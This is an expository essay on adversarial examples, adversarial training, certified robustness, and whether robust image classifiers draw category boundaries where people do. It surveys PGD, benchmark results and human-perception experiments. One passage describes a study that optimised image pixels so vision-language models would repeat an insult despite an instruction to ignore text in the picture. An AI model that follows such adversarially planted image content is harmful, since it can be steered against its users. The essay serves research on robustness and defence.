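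For comparison, the researchers trained networks on digits with random changes of the same maximum size. Networks trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, and those trained with a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 added to each pixel misclassified 90.4%. Random changes have almost no effect because their contributions to a weighted sum mostly cancel, as in the earlier calculation for ImageNet pictures. About half of them also move the score toward the correct label, which makes the example easier.

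It is easiest to see what adversarial training changes in a classifier that computes one weighted sum. Let the label y be −1 or +1 and the score be w·x + b. The classifier is right when the margin y(w·x + b) is positive. An attacker who can change each input value by ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

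ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

A weight helps only if it raises the average margin by more than the attacker can lower it. In the earlier example with a faint second coordinate, the coordinates averaged 1 and 0.01 in one class and −1 and −0.01 in the other. With ε = 0.02, a weight of 1 on the first coordinate adds 1 to the average margin and lets the attacker subtract 0.02. A weight of 1 on the second coordinate adds only 0.01 and also lets the attacker subtract 0.02, so its best weight is zero. Ignoring the second coordinate lowers ordinary accuracy from 92% to 84%. Some loss of ordinary accuracy is therefore unavoidable when faint patterns carry information found nowhere else in the image.

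### The min–max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal of adversarial training as

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ is the network's weights, L the loss, E the average over the training distribution and S the set of permitted perturbations, usually all those that change each pixel value by at most ε. The maximum is the attacker's problem, and the minimum is the trainer's. The label y is the same for every δ, which is the rule that nearby inputs keep their label. If the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any example has a permitted perturbation that fools the network.

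Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small version of the fast gradient sign step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. For CIFAR-10, they set ε to 8 and α to 2 on the 0–255 brightness scale, and took seven steps per image.

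Suppose one pixel value in a training image is 130, so the attack may move it between 122 and 138. PGD starts at a random point in that range, say 135. If the gradient shows that a higher value would raise the loss, the value becomes 137. Another step in the same direction would make it 139, so the projection returns it to 138. By then the other pixels have changed too, so a lower value may now raise the loss, in which case the next step gives 136. The attack does this for all 3,072 values at once. After the seventh step, the trainer computes the loss for the altered image with its original label and adjusts the weights to lower it. The next time the trainer uses the image, the attack starts from a new random point and uses the new weights.

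This procedure adjusts the weights as if the perturbation were fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. ReLU networks aren't smooth, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In the experiments, however, the loss on attacked examples fell steadily.

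To check the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs reached many different perturbations, but their losses were all similar. The researchers conjecture that no gradient-based attack will find perturbations with a much higher loss. The evidence can't rule out that a rare one exists.

When the perturbation budget was large, networks trained against a single-step attack learned to resist the few perturbations that the attack produced but remained vulnerable to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify ordinary images. A boundary that keeps the whole region around each example on one side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the examples.

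On MNIST with ε = 0.3, their best network got 98.8% of unaltered digits right and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, the network got 87.3% of unaltered images right, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

A network that follows the rule around its training images may not follow it around new ones. Communications of the ACM describes robust overfitting, in which resistance to attack improves at first, then worsens partway through training. Robey and his colleagues developed a version of adversarial training in which the attacker and the trainer no longer pursue exactly opposite goals. It reached about the same robustness as the usual method and avoided the decline.

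### Where the rule gives the wrong label

The rule must fail if ε is large enough. Mądry and colleagues note that when pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

At smaller budgets, the failure may not show up on the training examples. Two digits from different classes usually differ in at least one pixel by almost 1, the full range from black to white. No picture can then be within 0.4 of both digits, because that pixel would have to be within 0.4 of both values. A network can therefore give every picture within 0.4 of a training digit that digit's label without contradiction, even if some of those pictures now show another digit.

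Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found such pictures. They call a change within ε an invariance-based adversarial example if it alters the class people see but not the network's answer. The panda is a sensitivity-based example, in which only the network's answer changes. For each of 100 MNIST digits, the researchers looked for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original toward it as far as ε allowed. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand.

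Forty people then labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The automated method succeeded for 21% of the digits at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4, while 88% of the hand edits succeeded at ε = 0.4. Another version of the attack could change any pixel by any amount but changed as few pixels as possible. It succeeded for 55% of the digits, changing an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels.

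The table shows how often three networks gave the same label as people to digits whose class had changed. Binary-ABS is a defence that first turns each pixel fully black or fully white.

| Network | Changes up to 0.3 | Changes up to 0.4 | Few pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% | 47% |

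Each column covers a small number of digits, and the ordinary network also did badly on the first two kinds of change. But the direction is consistent, and when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, those with larger budgets were more robust to ordinary attacks and agreed less with people about these digits.

The trade-off arises because distance between pixels is a poor measure of similarity. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters a given image's class. Many images further away than ε* still show the original class. If training uses a budget below ε*, the network may mislabel those images, but if the budget is above ε*, training gives the wrong label to the image whose class has changed. For example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a total length of 19. Random noise of the same length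 was imperceptible, so no single budget for total length is right for both changes.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is provably as hard as the original task. The measure would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so anyone who had it could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

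Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the extreme case of a useless classifier that returns the same label for every input, so no perturbation can change its answer. They also show that one nearly perfect classifier can have both weaknesses. It has to distinguish the two spheres from the earlier experiment, with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, but it measures a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates. An attacker can move any point on the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ten unused coordinates, and the classifier's answer will stay the same. For a typical point, this takes a change of about 0.7. The attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere, shifting part of its length into the unused coordinates, until the classifier calls it an inner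 point. Testing only for changed answers would reveal no fault on the inner sphere.

Excessive invariance also occurs without adversarial training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that converts each ImageNet photograph into a list of as many numbers as the photograph contains, and can convert any such list back into a picture. The network picks a label using only the first 1,000 numbers, which are the logits. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18, and a gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152. The logits can therefore omit most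 of what people use to recognise an object. The researchers didn't limit the size of the changes, so these results don't show that the rule fails at any particular ε.

Adversarial training can make this worse by favouring a feature that is too robust. Tramèr and colleagues construct a case in which one number, either −0.5 or 0.5, determines the true class. A second number, either −1 or 1, has little connection with the class in general but nearly always has the same sign as the first in the training data. An attacker who can change each number by 0.6 can change the sign of the first but not the second. A network trained against this attacker will therefore use the second number as a shortcut, although the training data also contain the right feature. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be such a shortcut, since it helps identify an 8 and small changes hardly affect it.

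Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training reduced the problem, but networks trained against large perturbations still matched people's labels less often than the ordinary network did.

### What a certified radius guarantees

When an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, but a proof can rule out every attack within some distance of an input. A certified radius is a distance r within which the classifier provably gives every input the same label as the original. For a classifier with a single weighted sum and a limit on the change to each pixel, the exact radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁. With a score of 2.94 and 150,528 weights of average size 0.01, this is about 0.002. The proof doesn't show that the label is right, either for the original input or for the others, and it doesn't cover inputs further away. One MNIST network has a proof that, for 87% of test digits, it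 gives the test label to every picture within ε = 0.4, but people no longer see the original digit in many of those pictures. On the 100 pictures that Tramèr and colleagues generated automatically within that limit, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

### Robust accuracy in 2026 and its cost

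Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The RobustBench ranking lists the results, along with a lower figure when a different attack reduces accuracy further. Researchers usually let the attacks change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by up to 4 on ImageNet.

The best CIFAR-10 result in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 75.28% accuracy under attack, from a network that gets 93.6% of ordinary images right. It uses MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra operation to an adversarially trained network. That figure may be too high, because on CIFAR-100 an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced one such network's accuracy to 42.25%, from 44.78% under AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-100 result that has held up, from a paper published in 2023, is 42.66%, with 75.22% accuracy on ordinary images.

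Bunzel is mainly concerned that robust networks lose ordinary accuracy, a loss that papers on these networks rarely measure against a network trained without attacks. He compared 186 robust networks with the most accurate ordinary network for the same images and with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives averages, and its last two columns show how many percentage points of ordinary accuracy the robust networks lose.

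| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Loss against similar architecture | Loss against best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per value | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per value | 32.1% | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per value | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with similar architectures better measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also differ in design and sometimes in training data. It is still approximate, since about half of the matches use a related architecture whose accuracy was known. With only exact matches, the average loss ranges from 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 with the limit on total length to 14.0 for CIFAR-100. The most robust networks do better than these averages but are still less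 accurate than the best ordinary networks. The ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.9% on ordinary images, 13.1 points below the best ordinary network.

Combining a robust network with a more accurate one can recover some of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a method called MixedNUTS does this and reaches 83.08% accuracy on ordinary images and 41.80% under attack. Compared with the most robust single network, it gains almost eight points of ordinary accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. The added network has a different design, so the gain doesn't come from the mixing alone.

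### More data, larger networks and longer reasoning

Christiano expected adversarial training to succeed if the network was large enough and had enough data. The most direct test so far is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, which they made with image generators. They then fitted the loss with the formula

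L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, while E remains however large they become. The researchers also let B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resembled real ones.

They used the fitted formula to divide their computation between network size and data, and trained a network on 300 million images that reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network. That many operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

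These results support Christiano's view that size and data help, but the amounts needed make the method impractical by itself. The prediction extends about a billion times beyond the largest experiment. It also assumes one family of architectures and one way of training, so better methods could change the curve.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the labels. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label, even at 8 brightness steps. A network that recognised the new class in such an image would be marked wrong. They conclude that no amount of training can bring the score to 100% and that benchmarks should use only attacks that leave the class unchanged.

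Training on more ordinary images helps against a different kind of attack. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks, which include half-transparent geometric patterns, blur and changes of artistic style, are visible and don't use the network's gradient. A tenfold increase in training images lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points on average, and a tenfold increase in the number of weights lowered it by 13.4. By the paper's formula for data, the success rate falls only from about 36% to 23% as the number of images grows by a factor of about 18,000. Even that effect may not be due to data alone, because networks trained on more data also tended to be larger. The most robust network, with a success rate of 10.3%, was trained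 on a carefully selected collection less than a hundredth the size of the one used for some close competitors. These success rates aren't comparable with robust accuracy under a fixed ε.

Another proposal is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. This works well against many text attacks, but McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that it had done little against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues had earlier found that extra reasoning reduced the success rate of such attacks on OpenAI's o1-v only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the part of the model that processes the image is already fairly robust.

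They tested this on three related vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. They gave each model a photograph of baseball players with an insult written on it, and used PGD to alter the pixels so that the model would repeat the insult. They ran the attack with and without an instruction to ignore text in the picture, and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from success. After 300 steps, the loss for the most robust model was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. For the middle model, it was 7.0 without and 7.2 with. The attack on the model without adversarial training succeeded despite the instruction. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but a separate experiment gave the same pattern. Longer reasoning did little for a model built to reason step by step until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained its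 image-processing network.

### Inputs outside the trained budget

Adversarial training assigns labels to very little of the input space. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, the regions around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of that space. Adversarial training also moves the decision boundary away from ordinary test images, but the network has to extrapolate that behaviour from the training examples.

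The robustness learned in adversarial training may not extend far beyond the perturbation sizes used in training. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 0.3 loses most of its robustness when perturbations are slightly larger than 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the unwanted invariance does extend further, since a network trained with ε = 0.2 is more likely than an ordinary one to keep the same label when a perturbation of 0.3 or more changes the true class.

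Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, computed a perturbation with the fast gradient sign method and transformed it slightly before adding it to the image. Networks that had resisted both AutoAttack and the original one-step attack were vulnerable to this version. If the transformed perturbations stay within the perturbation budget used in training, AutoAttack missed errors there. If they exceed that budget, the networks stop being robust just beyond it.

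Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on images covered with half-transparent geometric patterns. The networks then performed well when the patterns had new shapes, but not when they had new colours. The variation in the training examples had taught the networks to ignore differences in shape but not in colour.

Adversarial training can make a network worse on unaltered photographs. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested robust versions of CLIP, which developers had trained further on perturbed images. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks mislabel them, although people get about 90% right, the robust versions averaged 34.17%, lower than ordinary CLIP. They also did worse on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat with a sign that reads "dog", averaging 31.6%. Their accuracy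 on standard ImageNet photographs was comparable to ordinary CLIP's, so a general loss of accuracy doesn't easily explain these results. SigLIP2, a newer model trained on different data, did better in nearly all the tests. Jia and colleagues recommend more varied and difficult training images, which would give a network examples of changes to ignore beyond those within ε.

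## Whether robust networks draw boundaries where people do

Researchers who measure robust accuracy assume that people would still give each altered image its original label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that no program can check this assumption. A computer can search for images that raise a network's loss, but whether such an image is an adversarial example depends on how it looks to people. By this standard, a robust classifier should change its label only where people would.

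### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for networks also affect people. They used ImageNet photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each photograph so that ten networks would put it in the other class of its pair, changing pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. To imitate the human eye, they made each network blur the picture more toward its edges.

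Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise, and pressed one of two buttons. People make mistakes at such short exposures even on unaltered photographs, which makes small effects measurable. The short exposures also leave little time for feedback between the brain's visual areas, so the brain works more like a network whose signals travel only forward.

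People made more mistakes on the altered photographs, but any noise might have that effect. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which almost never changed a network's answer. People made fewer mistakes with the flipped perturbations than with the originals. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the difference as 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently from the same data. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered toward "dog". They chose the label the picture was altered toward more often than chance for all three pairs of labels, so the perturbations do more than hide the original object.

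Veerabadran and colleagues object that 32 steps is more than researchers normally use against networks, and that such a large change may cover parts of the picture that people need. When they removed the time limit for cats and dogs, people still mislabelled 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. This difference can't be due to haste, but it could be because the changes covered details that people needed.

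### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) told people that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers and asked them to guess how it had labeled each picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that AlexNet labels a bagel. In eight experiments with 1,800 people, between 81% and 98% of participants matched the machine's labels more often than chance.

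Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure hides how often people disagreed with the machine. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, someone who chose the machine's label for two pictures counted as agreeing with it, and so would 45% of people choosing labels blindfolded. The table compares the original measure with the average share of pictures for which people chose the machine's label.

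| Pictures and choices | Chance | People above chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 62% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Coloured static, 8 pictures to match to a label | 12.5% | 81% | 29% |
| Altered digits, 9 other digits | 11% | 89% | 16% |
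| Photographs with noise in one corner, 2 labels | 50% | 87% | 73% |
| Objects with an altered surface, 2 labels | 50% | 83% | 60% |

Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people were guessing from superficial features. A network labels one fooling image, a glowing orange curve, "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. The researchers offered people the labels "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain such a curve. On ten pictures with labels chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People can therefore see some of the features the network responds to, but those features seldom lead them to a single label.

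Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They argue that this failure may reflect the limits of human eyes more than the categories people use, since such changes are often too small for a screen to display. If so, the panda is a poor test of whether people and networks classify gibbons the same way. A fairer test needs perturbations large enough for people to see.

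### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they wanted at pictures altered by 2 to 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The original object was the same in both, so it couldn't determine the choice. Each of three experiments had about 390 participants.

The simplest experiment used two versions of a cat photograph, one perturbed to make networks more confident in "cat" and the other to make them less confident. People tended to choose the first, but perhaps only because it was sharper. Another experiment compared a perturbation toward a new class with its mirror image, which has the same overall statistics but may be less visible. In the third, the researchers altered one copy of a picture toward one wrong class and a second copy toward another, then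 asked about each class in turn. People's answers changed with the question, so they weren't simply choosing the clearer picture. But the questions were strange, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

In all three experiments, people favoured the same version as the networks roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the experiment with two wrong classes, they did so 52% of the time when the changes were only 2 steps, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations. When people labelled single pictures, they made few errors even at 16 steps. The perturbations therefore influence people's judgement but usually do not move a picture across a boundary between people's categories.

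When people compared perturbations from a transformer with those from a convolutional network, they more often thought the transformer's looked like the target class. The transformer's perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and it relied somewhat more on shape. These results suggest that a network's perturbations affect people more when the network uses the same features people do.

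### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked whether the changes that fool an adversarially trained network also fool people. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three trained against perturbations with a total length of up to 1, 3 or 10.

The researchers' pictures have 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, so two pictures can be at most √150,528, or about 388, apart. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. They estimated that random perturbations up to a length of 30 don't affect what people see, and mostly tested network-generated perturbations within that limit. A change of length 30, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. That is small compared with the distance between photographs, but about five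 times as long as the largest change allowed by the usual ImageNet budget of 4 steps per value.

The researchers used projected gradient descent to attack each network with untargeted perturbations and with perturbations targeted at a particular wrong label. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without the flashes of noise that Elsayed and colleagues had used. After a blank screen, they had unlimited time to choose from nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers also showed simple triangles and circles to estimate how often each participant answered carelessly, and corrected the results for this.

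With perturbations of length 30 from the network trained at 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Perturbations from the networks trained at 1 and 10 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3, so more robustness didn't always make the perturbations more effective. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

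The perturbations could also make people see a particular animal. With perturbations of length 30, people chose the target label about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Moving a photograph the same distance toward a real picture of the target class didn't have this effect. The method also succeeded 55% of the time on photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time on random noise, although some of the pictures made from noise were unconvincing. Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes between human categories "wormholes".

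This is much stronger evidence of shared features than a preference of 52%. But people's boundaries weren't in quite the same places as the networks'. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on another robust network, trained from a different random seed. The experiment tested only perturbations that a ResNet-50 can find, so it may have missed other weaknesses in people. Gaziv and colleagues say they don't know whether every picture has a wormhole to every category.

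### Pictures that divide robust networks

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures that robust networks classify differently, then asked people to label the pictures. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four had adversarial training on ImageNet, with changes of at most 4 brightness steps to each pixel value.

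The researchers didn't start from photographs. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling those in ImageNet, and searched for settings that made one classifier confident in label A and another confident in label B. The search minimised

−ln p₁(A) − ln p₂(B),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. If both probabilities are 0.99, the total is only 0.02, but if one of them falls to 0.01, it is 4.6. A low total therefore requires both classifiers to be confident in different labels. The search adjusted 130 numbers, two of which set the mixture of the two classes in the generated picture. It tried 22 candidates in each round and concentrated the next round around the best ones. This method doesn't need the classifiers' gradients.

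The researchers made 1,008 pictures using eight classes, including lion, race car and golden retriever. Sixty people each judged 168 of them without a time limit, giving ten judgments per picture. For each picture, they chose between the two labels and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

Each of the four networks matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people agreed on, or when people were certain. When confidence was also taken into account, people's answers were weakly related to those of the two convolutional networks.

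The four networks' scores had to average 50%, because the two networks used to make each picture give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches each person's choice. A single network could still have scored well above 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who judged pictures as one of the networks did, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of their answers. With real people, all four scores were near 50%, so none of the networks was clearly closer to people than the others.

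The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures, which provides better evidence of a general mismatch. These networks matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The ones with higher robust accuracy did not reliably match people more often.

Even so, the search selected these pictures for disagreement between robust networks, so agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher. The experiment also includes no networks with ordinary training, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings boundaries closer to human ones. Reznik and colleagues cite work by Golan and colleagues on digits and CIFAR-10 which suggests that it does. In that work, when an ordinary network and a robust one disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one.

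### Whether the two results conflict

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether a change that moves a picture across a robust network's boundary also moves it across the human one. Reznik and colleagues looked for pictures that two networks classify differently. The results of both studies can be true.

Suppose the evidence for "dog" over "cat" in a picture runs from 0 to 1. One robust network switches to "dog" at 0.25, people switch at 0.5 and another network switches at 0.6. A perturbation that raises the evidence from 0 to 0.8 changes all three answers. But a search for pictures on which the two networks disagree will find ones between 0.25 and 0.6. People agree with the second network about the pictures below 0.5 and with the first about those above it. The networks use the same evidence as people, but neither reliably predicts people's answers on the pictures the search finds.

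The real mismatch must go further than in the example. There, the networks disagree only about pictures close to the human boundary, so people should hesitate over them. In the experiment, people were often certain and often unanimous, but the networks still matched them only about half the time. The networks therefore seem to respond to features that people ignore, or to weigh shared features very differently.

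Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to adversarial training, which specifies labels only within a small distance of the training photographs, whereas the generated pictures could be much further away. This explains only part of the mismatch, because the most effective perturbations in Gaziv and colleagues' study were also ten times as long as those used to train the network. A robust network can therefore respond as people do well beyond its training distance in some directions, while its boundaries differ from theirs in others.

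The two teams also tested networks trained in different ways. Gaziv and colleagues mostly used networks trained with a limit on the total length of the change, and found that networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel value were significantly worse at steering people's answers. Reznik and colleagues tested only the second kind. Neither team put the same networks through both tests, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the training.

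Zack Davis took the wormholes as a clue that better methods might remove the hidden errors in a network's categories. The results of Reznik and colleagues weaken that argument. A network can share enough features with people that its adversarial examples change what people see, yet a search through generated pictures can still find many that it confidently classifies differently from people.

Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images in each class look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, such classifiers have predicted people's answers better than ordinary classifiers have, but nobody has shown that this training produces human-like boundaries at the scale of ImageNet. It also doesn't guarantee protection against small perturbations, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with their model of digits.

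### Human judgement as a standard

If a small change makes people call a frog a dog, the change may have fooled them, or it may have turned the picture into one of a dog. Researchers have drawn both conclusions. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an altered digit's class had changed when most people gave it a new label. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that a perturbation had fooled people who mislabelled a briefly shown cat, because people with more time generally still saw a cat.

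By that rule, the pictures with wormholes may not be adversarial examples for people. The effect hardly varied across viewing times up to 800 milliseconds, but Gaziv and colleagues didn't report a test without a time limit. If people still see a dog when they look carefully, a robust network whose output changes to "dog" is correct by the human standard. The assumption that no perturbation of length 30 can change a picture's class would then be wrong.

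Elsayed and colleagues argue that adversarial examples should be defined by mistakes rather than by disagreement with people, because under the second definition people could never have adversarial examples of their own. For instance, whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. How a protein folds doesn't either. The philosopher Cameron Buckner notes that AlphaFold, a neural network, won a protein-folding competition on its first attempt, and speculates that it relies on patterns too complex for people to grasp. In such cases, human judgement is only one way to extrapolate from the evidence, and a network's way may be better.

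When the labels "cat" and "dog" are supposed to record what people would call a picture, human judgement is the standard for correctness, even if another way of dividing up the pictures would be simpler or more useful. An altered photograph could instead be labelled by what was in front of the camera, but a heavily altered picture no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to fool people who have unlimited time to look will need a better source of correct answers than people's own labels.

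People also differ in where they draw boundaries. Pairs of participants in the study by Reznik and colleagues disagreed almost a fifth of the time. Using the majority answer as the standard hides this variation, and the correct label is unclear when the ten participants split evenly.

The robust networks also draw different boundaries from one another. Pairs of them agreed on only 67.2% of the pictures, about as often as they agreed with people. Buckner suggests that scientists could apply many learning methods to the same data and give more credit to the features that all of them find. By that test, the networks' departures from human judgement look more like quirks of individual networks than features of lions and race cars that they all detect. The evidence is limited, though, because the search was designed to find pictures that divide robust networks.

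These experiments also don't show how robust people are. An attacker can calculate a network's gradient but not a brain's, so researchers can test people only with pictures made for networks. Reznik and colleagues mention that Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested each person may have unique weaknesses, which nobody has found because experiments can't easily target an individual. If he is right, people who label the results of a powerful search may make mistakes that ordinary tests of their judgement would miss. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could alter photographs to influence many viewers slightly, for example by making a politician seem more trustworthy, but they tested only categories such as cats and bottles.

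In all of these experiments, people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as the classifiers did. Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between an object that looks like something and an object that appears to actually be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anybody thinking it is one. Someone who picks "bagel" for a golden blob may therefore choose the same label as the network because it is the best one available, while believing that the picture shows no bagel.

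## Declining to answer and keeping several candidate classifiers

People who labelled the golden blob "bagel" had no way to say that it wasn't one. Most classifiers have the same limitation, because softmax divides all of the probability among the known labels. Programmers can let a classifier decline to answer when its training examples don't determine the label. They can also keep several classifiers that fit the training examples, and ask a person to label a few of the inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

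### Two worlds with the same examples

Suppose a teacher uses a word to mean "dog" in one possible world and "small and black" in another. In both worlds, the teacher shows a learner the same small black dogs, and the same assortment of things that are neither dogs nor small and black. Because the learner gets the same information in both worlds, it has to treat a white poodle the same way in both. If it answers that the word applies to the poodle, it is wrong in the second world, and if it answers that the word doesn't apply, it is wrong in the first. A more intelligent learner would have the same problem, since it still couldn't tell which world it was in. The only way to avoid being wrong in one of the worlds is to decline to answer.

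Taken literally, the argument rules out all learning. For any new photograph of a cat, there is a possible world in which the teacher meant "cats, except in this photograph". A learner that answered only when its label was right in every possible world could never label anything new, yet people learn each other's concepts from a handful of examples. So the argument matters in practice only for worlds worth taking seriously, and inductive bias, not the examples, has to determine which worlds those are.

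The tennis example shows how a cautious learner could work. If the learner considers only rules that require a particular sky, a particular temperature or both, three rules fit the labelled days: "sunny", "warm", and "sunny and warm". All three accept a warm, sunny day and reject a cold, cloudy one, so the learner can answer in those cases. They give different answers for cold, sunny days and warm, cloudy days, so the learner asks for the label in those cases. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so two questions are always enough to leave a single rule.

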